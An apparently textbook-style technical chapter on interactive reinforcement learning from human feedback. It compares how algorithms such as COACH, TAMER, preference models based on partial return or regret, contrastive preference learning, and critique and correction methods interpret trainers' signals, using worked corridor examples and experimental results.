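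The original COACH, working from the same compressed images, sometimes kept repeating one action whatever feedback it received. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that it lacked enough processing between the image features and the choice of action. The update rule can also cause this problem, because updates shrink as the probability of the chosen action approaches 1. With the softmax policy and a learning rate of 0.5, an agent that turns back at C with probability 0.9 needs about eleven punishments of −1 before it is more likely to enter the house than to turn back. At a probability of 0.999, it needs about a thousand.

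The TurtleBot used a variant that changes the preference for the chosen action directly, by the learning rate times the feedback. With that rule, 14 punishments would be enough even at a probability of 0.999. A designer can avoid locking by using this variant, adding an entropy bonus, or capping the probabilities.

The trainers commented less often as Deep COACH improved, which is what diminishing returns predicts. But they knew the theory, so this is weak evidence of how other people would behave.

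### When the feedback is something else

A designer may not know whether a trainer will give rewards, labels or advantages. MacGlashan and colleagues tested all three kinds of feedback with a simulated trainer in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a row of forbidden cells. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
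|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 for forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Correctness: +1 for each correct move, with the same +5 and −1 | Avoided finishing | Learned best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| True advantage | Slow; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

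Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH without a trace also did well with correctness feedback, which is encouraging for a designer who is unsure what the trainer means. The results in the TAMER column are less certain, because the update printed in the paper adds each comment to a running total, while standard TAMER moves a prediction towards the comment.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for a version of COACH with guarantees for all three kinds of feedback. Their Episodic COACH, or E-COACH, starts a new trace for each run and doesn't let it fade. It also multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ:

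e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α γᵗ f e

With *reward feedback*, the trace credits each action with all the rewards that follow it, discounted by γ. This gives the same average update as REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm, so E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but some changes would still improve the policy.

With *advantage feedback*, the later comments average zero, so each action's credit equals its own advantage on average. The average update is again the policy gradient.

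With *policy feedback*, the trainer gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is always correct collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest possible total, so maximising the total means following the trainer's policy.

The argument for policy feedback assumes that sum never ends, but in the corridor it ends when the agent enters the house. From C, entering earns 1. Turning back earns 0, but the agent can then earn 1 by stepping right at B, and can repeat this loop forever. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 4.7, and it is worth more than entering at any γ above about 0.62. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover tasks that end at a goal. Sending the agent back to the start and continuing to give feedback would restore the guarantee.

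E-COACH has the same difficulty with any fixed feedback that contains a positive reward cycle, because it maximises the discounted total of the feedback. With the corridor's usual trainer, who gives +1 and −0.5, looping gives a higher total than entering the house at γ = 0.9. COACH without a trace treats each comment separately and learns to enter the house.

Shah and colleagues developed E-COACH because the original COACH ignores the discount factor. They give an example with five states in which going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but an algorithm that ignores discounting compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

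Setting λ to 0.5 in the original COACH would fix this example, because the trace would then discount later rewards correctly. The update would still lack E-COACH's γᵗ factor, which gives less weight to later decisions in a run. This weighting matters when states share parameters, because improving the policy in one state can then make it worse in another.

Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH in a ten-by-ten grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback and did badly with reward feedback because it ignores later rewards.

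### Where people's praise differs from advantage

*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, describes the advantage model as a more accurate account of how human feedback changes during training. The model captures the effect of past behaviour, but several findings conflict with the idea that human feedback literally equals the advantage.

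To calculate an advantage, a trainer would need to know the agent's policy, but can only watch its actions. People seem to be good at judging overall ability from actions. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues in which participants watched one scripted dog improve, ratings of the dog's ability had average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with its true ability. Ratings of its improvement since the previous day were less accurate, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. An advantage is also more specific than ability or improvement, because it requires an estimate of what the agent usually does in one particular state.

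This estimate is especially hard if the agent always takes its most likely action, as Deep COACH does to make its behaviour easier to follow. Such an agent enters the house every time, whether it gives that action a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The trainer may therefore think the agent has mastered the task and stop praising it. If the probability is still only 0.51, a single mistaken −0.5 would be enough to make an agent with the softmax policy above turn back.

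Praise also continues after mastery. Ho and colleagues found that praise for correct steps declined in both experiments but never reached 0, whereas a true advantage would fall to 0. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that such a decline could also happen because trainers get tired and comment less, which is why they designed an experiment around the sign of the feedback.

In the shorter of the two experiments, people gave stronger praise for steps nearer the house. This fits the advantage interpretation better, because the random walker's advantages also rise towards the house. The longer experiment showed no reliable difference.

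Positive reward cycles are also evidence against a literal advantage reading. If moves have certain outcomes and γ = 1, the value of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state, so

A(s, a) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Summing this around a loop adds and subtracts each state's value once, so the values cancel and only the loop's true reward remains. In the corridor, a trip from C to B and back sums to −2 under any policy, which matches the sums in the earlier table: −5 + 3, −2.78 + 0.78, −2.23 + 0.23 and −2 + 0.

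Designers use the same cancellation in *potential-based reward shaping*, which Bahrpeyma treats as the classic safe way to add rewards. The designer assigns a number to each state, and each step's added reward is the new state's discounted number minus the old state's number. This leaves the best policies unchanged. If a trainer gave exact advantages for one fixed policy, even an agent that maximised the total feedback would go straight into the house.

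Participants in Ho and colleagues' experiments gave more praise than criticism for some loops, so their feedback cannot be the true advantage in a task where walking in circles gains nothing. This conclusion is somewhat weaker for the first experiment, because each clip showed a different dog and participants had no single policy in mind. People might also compress the scale, for example by responding equally strongly to values of −5 and +3, and then add some encouragement.

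The single-dog experiment is harder to reconcile with treating feedback as advantage. After two perfect days, every true advantage is zero or negative, and no rescaling that leaves zero in place can turn these into net praise. Yet the trainers still gave net praise for the loop on the final day. They also praised the loop's first three steps, which were correct, so a lower opinion of the dog after it went wrong can't explain all the praise.

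People also disagree about how to score the same mistake. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. A wrong selection could contain some of the right cards or satisfy some of the rules. Only the number of right cards reliably affected the score for nine people, only the rules did for seven, and both did for the other twenty.

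These two properties of the current selection explained 84 per cent of the variation in a typical person's scores. Comparison with the robot's earlier attempts could therefore explain little of the variation, although participants knew that the robot wasn't learning during the session. In simulations, the scoring strategy also affected how well a model learned the game, so the size of a score can matter even when everyone wants the same result.

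COACH can still succeed because it does not need exact advantages. Without an eligibility trace, and with a trainer whose feedback does not change during training, it moves towards the action with the highest average feedback in each state, much like TAMER. Continued praise for a correct action only makes that action more likely. COACH does better than TAMER when praise weakens during training.

A designer can check how close a trainer comes to true advantages by averaging the comments in each familiar state over the agent's own choices. True advantages average zero. If the average is clearly positive, the agent should use a short trace and avoid replaying old praise. Other warning signs are:

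- an action probability close to 1 that punishment barely changes, which suggests that the policy has locked
- a detour that becomes more common although the trainer punishes it, which suggests that the trace is crediting it with later praise
- an early, clumsy version of a behaviour that returns after the agent has learned a better one, which suggests that replay is using outdated comments

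## Reward or regret when people compare two behaviours

TAMER, Advise and COACH rely on a trainer who comments on single moves. A trainer can instead watch two short clips of the agent and pick the better one. In this *preference comparison*, the trainer doesn't score the clips, so it doesn't matter how generous they are with praise. The designer still has to decide how to interpret the choice, and the two main interpretations are again reward and advantage.

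### Two clips with the same reward

The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. The reward added up over the steps of a clip is its *partial return*, R. The probability that the trainer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is a logistic function of the difference:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent, and 4 gives 98 per cent. The trainer therefore chooses almost at random between similar clips and reliably between very different ones.

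The program starts with a guess at the reward function and calculates how probable the trainer's choices would be if the guess were right. It adjusts the guess to make those choices more probable. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return under the learned reward.

Suppose one clip shows the agent retreating from C to B to A in the corridor, and another shows it advancing from A to B to C. The true reward is −1 per step, so both clips have a partial return of −2 and the model predicts that people will pick each equally often. Most people would surely pick the advance. Any two clips of two steps have the same partial return here, so a trainer who judged by partial return would choose at random, and the agent would learn nothing.

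Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a)

The star means the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A\* is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for a best move and negative for any other. The preference formula is the same except that regret₂ − regret₁ replaces R₁ − R₂.

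Under the best policy, A, B and C have values of −3, −2 and −1. Stepping back from B or C has an optimal advantage of −2 because it wastes two steps, the step back and the one needed to undo it.

| Clip | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat, C to B to A | −2 | 4 |
| Advance, A to B to C | −2 | 0 |

The regret model predicts that the trainer will choose the advance 98 per cent of the time. Unlike the advantage in COACH, regret is measured against a standard that stays the same while the agent learns.

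When each move has only one possible outcome, regret is also the value of the starting state minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the final state. For the retreat, that is −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4. Partial return leaves out both state values. Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet.

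The models also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it has positive regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are asked. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

### What people chose

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught online participants a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move costs money. They designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, which should put the regret model at a disadvantage. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

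Each model's error was measured with the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Guessing 50 per cent every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent. Regret therefore fits better, but neither model predicts single choices well.

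A second analysis covered only pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. People tended to pick the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This tendency should not have appeared if people judged by partial return alone.

The regret model's better fit mattered most when data were scarce. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to improve the partial return model's results. Without these, that model led to worse driving than random moves.

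Later data also favour regret over partial return. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran four experiments in games where the outcome of each move was certain. Each experiment had a control group that received no special instructions. In all four control groups, lower regret correctly predicted more choices (56 to 73 per cent) than higher partial return did (49 to 60 per cent). However, this study and the earlier one share several researchers and use similar grid games, and participants in both had learned the reward function beforehand.

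In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that a trainer may not know the best policy and so cannot estimate regret. They assume that people add the reward in the clip to the reward they expect the displayed policy to earn afterwards. The trainer then only has to imagine the agent continuing with the same policy. For the random walker, the retreat earns −1 on the first step and an expected −13 afterwards, or −14 in total. The advance earns −1 and then an expected −7, or −8 in total, so this model also favours the advance.

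Unlike regret, this total does not account for where a clip starts. If the random walker goes from C to B and back to C, the clip scores −8, the same as the advance, although it wastes two steps and the advance wastes none. The regret model predicts an 88 per cent preference for the advance.

Assmus and colleagues tested their algorithm with simulated choices that followed their own model, so the results don't show whether people judge this way. But their analysis helps a designer choose the clip length. With very short clips, the choice depends mostly on the trainer's guess about the future, while longer clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the total viewing time.

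### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

To see whether enough data could make up for a poor preference model, Knox and colleagues asked what an agent could learn from infinitely many choices covering every possible pair of clips. They call a preference model *identifiable* if such choices, made according to the model, are always enough to determine the best policies.

The regret model is identifiable, meaning that any reward function that reproduces people's choices has the same best policies as the one behind those choices. Regret cannot fall below 0, and only clips made up entirely of best moves reach 0. The choices determine which clips share the top rank, and those clips determine which moves are best in each state.

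The partial return model can fail even with unlimited data. Changing the reward in the corridor from −1 to +1 per step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the best policy changes, because an agent that receives +1 per step should never enter the house. This problem can arise in any task whose length depends on what the agent does.

The partial return model can also fail when the trainer never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average, and the agent should play safe. In both cases, a trainer who judges by partial return ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the trainer's choices don't reveal whether the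 agent should gamble. Occasional mistakes would help, because their frequency shows how far apart the outcomes are in value. A trainer who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even after watching it lose.

A third problem is that the partial return of a single-step clip doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the choices cannot show how much the trainer cares about future reward.

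### When the learned reward is really an advantage

The partial return model has nevertheless produced many successful agents. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both models give each step a number, add up the numbers over each clip, and put the difference between the two clips' totals into the same logistic function. The program therefore fits the numbers to the trainer's choices in the same way under either model. If the trainer judges by regret, the learned numbers approximate the optimal advantages, even if the designer calls them rewards.

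An agent that maximises the sum of exact optimal advantages still behaves correctly. The proof is short:

1. In every state, the best move has an optimal advantage of 0 and every other move has a negative one.
2. If the agent receives these numbers as rewards, its return can never exceed 0. It can always get 0 by choosing a best move each time, so every state has an optimal value of 0.
3. The value of a move is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Since the next state is worth 0, the value of a move is just its optimal advantage.
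4. The moves with the highest value are therefore the ones that were best under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

In the corridor, the agent would receive 0 for each step right, −2 for stepping left at B or C, and −1 for stepping left at A. Detours would never increase its total, so it would have no reason to loop as the reward maximiser did. It also wouldn't need to plan ahead, because it could take the move with the highest number.

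Learned numbers contain errors, however, and comparing clips of equal length does not reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose the program learns numbers that are all 1.2 too high. Stepping right is then worth 1.2, and stepping left at B or C is worth −0.8. A round trip from C to B and back adds up to +0.4, so an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum never enters the house. An agent that always takes the move with the highest number goes straight in, because 1.2 is still more than −0.8.

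If the numbers are too low, every loop can instead lose reward, so the agent tries to end the run as soon as it can. This is harmless in the corridor, but it would ruin a task in which the agent should keep going.

Knox and colleagues predicted that the loop with the highest total would determine the direction of the bias. The agent avoids ending the task if that total is positive and tries to end it if the total is negative. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated trainers who judged by regret. In each run, they compared an agent that added up the learned numbers with one that took the highest number in each state. The two agents' performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference went in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal.

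A designer can reduce the bias by letting clips continue after the task has ended, with a fixed reward of 0 for each step of waiting. In the corridor, one clip might show the agent entering the house from C and then waiting for a step, and another might show it walking from B to C and into the house. Both have zero regret, so the trainer chooses each equally often. If every real step carried an error of +1.2, the clips would total 1.2 and 2.4, so the program has to bring the error down to 0 to fit the even split. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, such clips moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

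The designer can check for the problem by looking at the highest learned number in each familiar state. If the trainer judges by regret, these numbers should all be near 0. Another warning sign is an agent that hovers beside the goal or rushes to end every run.

### Learning the policy without a reward

If comparisons reveal which moves are best, the program can skip the reward and learn the policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α sets the size of the bonus. For the best policy in this setting,

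A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

where π\*(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The program can therefore replace each advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a probability:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L₁ − L₂)), where L = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

It then adjusts the policy until these probabilities match the trainer's choices. This is supervised learning, like fitting TAMER's predictions, and it needs no reinforcement learning afterwards.

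Suppose α = 1 and γ = 1 in the corridor, and the policy steps right with the same probability everywhere. If that probability is 0.5, the formula predicts an even split between preferences for the advance and the retreat. If it is 0.9, each step of the advance is nine times as likely as a step of the retreat, so the predicted odds of preferring the advance are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If the trainer prefers the advance 98 per cent of the time, the best fit is a probability of about 0.88.

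The method also avoids the unknown constant. A policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the same amount can't be added to every log probability.

It has a different weakness when there are few comparisons, because many policies then fit the choices equally well, including some that favour moves the trainer has never seen. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the total for the rejected clip by a number between 0 and 1. The program then scores better if it keeps its probability on moves that appear in the clips, even the rejected ones, than if it shifts that probability to unknown moves.

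Experiments on six simulated robot-arm tasks compared contrastive preference learning with a method that learns a reward and then a policy. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks when the robot received exact measurements. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning took 10.2 hours to learn from images, compared with 16.5 for the other method, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

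In these tests, a program chose between behaviours by regret, as the method assumes. Results with real people's choices were more mixed. The next table shows scores for two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops, where higher is better. The expert data came with 100 human comparisons and the replay data with 500. Preference Transformer learns a reward that can depend on earlier steps in the clip.

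| Data | Reward, then policy | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the result on the Walker replay data was poor because one person labelled the clips by fixed rules, which may not match regret. With so few comparisons, they also had to train a separate model to predict the person's choices and label more clips. The method assumes that the designer knows the trainer's discount factor, which is hard to find out.

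### Language models and the single step

Direct preference optimization, a common way to tune language models, is a special case of contrastive preference learning. In this case, both clips start from the same state, which is the conversation so far, and each clip has one step, which is the model's answer.

Other developers used comparisons to learn a score for answers and then trained the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Knox and colleagues examined this approach in systems from 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT and Llama 2. The developers treated the score as a reward but trained the model as if the conversation ended after each answer, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because an answer also affects the rest of the conversation.

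If the score is an optimal advantage, it already takes the future into account, as with TAMER, so choosing the answer with the highest score is correct at any discount factor. The program does the same calculations under both interpretations, so the success of these systems doesn't show which one is right.

The difference would matter if a developer added up scores over a long conversation, because the unknown constant could reward the model for prolonging the conversation or cutting it short. It also matters when the agent's surroundings change. If someone moved the corridor's house to the left of A, the true reward of −1 per step would still be correct, but the old advantages would send the agent the wrong way.

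According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most language models are still trained on comparisons of single responses, where the two interpretations largely coincide. They expect the choice between them to matter more as developers train models for longer tasks.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit a given model. They used three kinds of influence in the delivery game. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others were taught to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. For a third group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

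The table lists the share of choices that the intended model predicted correctly. Each group had about 10 people in the experiment with lessons, about 9 in the one with the changed question, and about 40 in the one where people saw the numbers.

| Influence | Intended model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
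| Lessons, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Lessons, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lessons, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Lessons, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All four increases for partial return were statistically significant. For regret, only the numbers on screen and the lessons in the same game had a significant effect. People already leaned towards regret, which left less room for improvement. Those who learned about regret and then had to learn a new game also found it harder to concentrate than those who learned about partial return.

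Showing people the numbers on the screen is no use in practice, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. Changing the question takes no extra effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a further experiment, the van could enter tunnels that came out at random places, and one question was meant to make people consider both the outcome of a clip and the van's final position. The researchers intended this question to make people's choices fit a different model, but it made them fit the regret model significantly better.

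Choices that fit the model better usually led to better learned rewards. The main exception was the group taught about partial return, whose choices followed the model closely but often produced rewards that led to poor driving. Few of their clips ended early, so the comparisons gave little information about the constant added to the reward at each step. Adding 50 simulated comparisons that included early endings improved the results.

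One objection is that this changes the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes how people express their aims, but not the aims themselves. Their experiments partly support this. The participants' aim was to earn as much money as possible, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against it, but a designer who is still trying to discover what trainers want cannot do the same.

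After the lessons, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. People taught partial return were told to ignore how well the van might do later, so some of them were probably applying the rule against their own judgment.

People's answers can be distorted even when nobody teaches them how to compare behaviours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that people change their answers when they know they are training an AI system, and compare collecting preferences to designing a survey. When asked "Which path do you prefer?", each person has to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decision. A question that specifies which to judge makes the answers easier to interpret, and seems less intrusive than teaching people a rule they disagree with. Either way, the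 designer can show the finished agent to trainers who haven't been taught a rule and ask whether it behaves as they want.

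## Learning from critiques that say what was wrong

A preference comparison shows the agent which of two clips is better, but not why. If the worse clip contains one mistake among several good moves, the agent may need many comparisons to find it. A critique can identify the mistake directly, and can also give the direction in which to change the action or explain why the action was wrong.

Suppose an untrained agent in the corridor walks from A to B to C, turns back to B, returns to C and enters the house. Only the third of its five steps is wrong. One trainer scores the whole run −0.5, which applies to every step. Another gives −0.5 to the third step alone. The table shows how each score affects a COACH agent with the same softmax policy and learning rate (0.5) as before.

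| Cell | Probability of stepping right at the start | After the score for the whole run | After the critique of the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The score makes the agent less likely to step right at A and B, where it did nothing wrong. It has no effect at C, because the agent stepped both left and right there and the two changes cancel. Scores can still work over many runs, since runs with detours score worse on average than straight walks. But given that exactly one of five steps was wrong, identifying it takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, and a good-or-bad score carries at most one.

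A reason can apply more widely than a mark on one step. "Left at C was wrong" covers only C, while "you turned away from the door" also covers B and would still apply if someone moved the door.

### Marking good and bad steps

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010), trainers review a recording of the agent's behaviour. They can scroll to any point and mark any action available there as good or bad, including actions the agent didn't take. The agent then practises on its own, using both the marks and the task reward, before the next review.

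The method assumes that several actions may be acceptable in each state and that the trainer marks only some of them. For each state with marks, it calculates the probability P that the policy picks an acceptable action:

P = δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) π(c⁺) + (ε⁻ − δ) π(c⁻)

Here π(c⁺) and π(c⁻) are the policy's total probabilities for the actions marked good and bad. The error rates of the two kinds of mark are ε⁺ and ε⁻, and δ is the chance that an unmarked action is acceptable. Judah and colleagues assumed no errors and set δ to ½, which gives

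P = ½ [1 + π(c⁺) − π(c⁻)]

If a robot has five equally likely moves and one is marked bad, P is 0.4. The robot can raise P to 0.5 by never making that move, however it chooses among the other four. If one move is marked good instead, P is 0.6, and the robot can raise it to 1 by always making that move.

The agent adjusts its policy to maximise

J = λU + (1 − λ) Σ log P

where U is the return it estimates from practice and λ sets how much practice counts compared with the critiques. Judah and colleagues found that the best λ varied widely between trainers. Their agent therefore tried 11 values from 0 to 1, tested the policy that each one produced, and kept the best. A careless trainer then loses influence automatically, as long as the task reward is reliable.

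Ten people used the system to teach five soldiers to fight five enemies in the strategy game Wargus. The researchers later retrained agents on the marks from four of these people, the best and the worst trainer on each of two maps. A positive score is the number of hit points the agent's side had left after winning, and a negative score means it lost.

| Trainer | Marks | Score without practice | Score after 100 practice battles |
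|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, nobody | 0 | −231 | −79 |
| Map 1, trainer 3 | 115 | −96 | 93 |
| Map 1, trainer 4 | 33 | 160 | 161 |
| Map 2, nobody | 0 | −211 | −34 |
| Map 2, trainer 1 | 36 | 21 | 88 |
| Map 2, trainer 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 |

Even after 500 battles, agents without critiques scored only −7 on the first map and 12 on the second. On the first map, 33 marks from one person helped more than 115 from another. Some of trainer 3's marks apparently did harm. With no practice, using three quarters of this trainer's marks instead of half lowered the score from −86 to −130. With 100 practice battles, the same increase raised the score from −9 to 77.

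The live sessions went less well. Nine of the ten people reached a score of 50 with a version that learned from critiques alone, but only six did with the full system, even though they had an hour with it instead of half an hour. They had to wait 3 to 7 minutes for each of its practice sessions, and most gave it only about half as many marks. After practice, the agent sometimes seemed to ignore earlier critiques, which frustrated them.

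### Choosing a run for the trainer to split up

Marking actions one at a time is slow. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), the trainer instead splits a run into good and bad stretches. In the corridor, one mark before the wrong step and one after it would label all five steps.

Their method, ARC, uses the labels to infer a reward function. Each candidate reward function implies an action value Q for every move, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The probabilities of the two labels are

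P(good) = e^αQ(s, a) / Σ e^αQ(s, b)

P(bad) = 1 − P(good)

The sum is over all actions b available in the state, and α is the agent's confidence in the labels. ARC multiplies the probabilities of all the labels to get the likelihood of a reward function.

With α = 1 and the true reward of −1 per step, stepping right is better than stepping left by 1 at A and by 2 at B and C. The correct label therefore has a probability of 0.73 for the step at A and 0.88 for each of the other four steps, and the product is 0.44. Under a rival reward function of 0 everywhere, every label has a probability of ½ and the product is 0.03. The five labels make the true reward function 14 times as likely as its rival, while the label for the wrong step alone would make it only 1.8 times as likely.

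The formula suits states with a single best move. If two moves are equally good, it gives each at most a 50% chance of being labelled good, although a careful trainer would label both good.

ARC also chooses which run to show:

1. It draws a sample of reward functions that fit the labels so far. It does this by repeatedly making small random changes to a reward function and keeping each change with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new function fits.
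2. For each sampled reward function, it generates a run by an agent that maximises it. The run then has a consistent purpose, which makes it easier for a person to judge than a string of unrelated actions.
3. It goes through each run step by step and estimates how much a "good" or a "bad" label would change its beliefs about the reward, weighting each change by the probability of that label. It then assumes the more probable label and moves on. Later steps count for less, because their estimates rest on more assumptions.
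4. It shows the trainer the run with the highest total, adds the new labels and starts again.

Cui and Niekum tested ARC with a program as the trainer on 100 random eight-by-eight grids for each level of difficulty. Runs of eight steps needed two marks on average. A rival method requested the correct action in the eight states where its choice of action was most uncertain. It learned faster per round at first, but ARC had nearly caught up after 12 rounds. Per unit of effort, ARC did better than both this method and one that showed random runs.

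That last result depends on how they measured effort. They counted placing a mark as the same effort as demonstrating one action, and didn't count the time spent watching the run. The simulated trainer never made mistakes in the main experiments. In a separate test, up to 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, which slowed learning, though a lower α helped. ARC also takes a lot of computation, because it draws two new samples of reward functions for every step of every candidate run.

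### "More", "less", "to the left"

When actions are quantities, such as speeds or angles, a trainer can give the direction of the correction without knowing the exact value. If a robot steers too far left, for example, the trainer can tell it to steer further right, whereas "bad" alone would not indicate which way to steer.

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar (2019), in *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback*, built on this idea with an algorithm called COACH, for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". It is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, which treats praise as advantage. The neural network versions share a name too, since Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, call their corrective method Deep COACH, or D-COACH. Readers can tell the algorithms apart by their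 feedback, since +1 means "good" in MacGlashan's and "more" in Celemin's.

In the corrective version, the trainer's signal h is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no correction. The agent keeps a prediction H of the correction to expect in each situation. When a correction arrives, it updates this prediction and then the action a:

H ← H + β (h − H)

a ← a + |H| h e

The designer chooses the learning rate β and the maximum correction e. In the full method, H and a are weighted sums of features, so a correction also affects similar situations.

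Suppose a robot drives along the corridor at a speed of 0.4, with β = 0.5 and e = 0.2. The trainer says "more" three times and then "less".

| Correction | H | Change in speed | New speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| More | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.65 |
| More | 0.88 | +0.18 | 0.83 |
| Less | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.81 |

Repeated corrections in one direction suggest that the speed is far from the target, so the robot makes larger changes. A reversal suggests that the robot has just passed the target, so it makes a smaller change. The drawback is that the robot barely changes its speed after the first "less", so a trainer who has changed their mind has to repeat the correction.

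D-COACH replaces H with a store of past corrections. It saves each one as a target, a + he, and trains the network on these targets repeatedly. Training on old targets can undo later corrections. After the first "more" at a speed of 0.4, the stored target is 0.6, and replaying it later would slow down a robot that already drives at 0.8. The store has a limited size, so such targets eventually disappear.

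Neither version can continue to improve without the trainer. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a network φ to predict the correction for any action in any situation. The agent proposes an action and repeatedly adds the predicted correction to it,

a ← a + φ(s, a)

until the action stops changing or the agent reaches a set limit. During training, the agent does this in every second run and acts by itself in the others. It learns from the task reward throughout, so the corrections only help it find rewarding actions sooner.

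Schiavi and colleagues compared corrections with good-or-bad labels in simulated billiards and in a task where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions. A program supplied the feedback in both tasks. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training time by about a third, and it took five times as many good-or-bad labels to do the same. The robot needed 350 to 500 corrections or almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels. It needed even fewer demonstrations, only 50 to 100, probably because heading straight for the goal usually worked.

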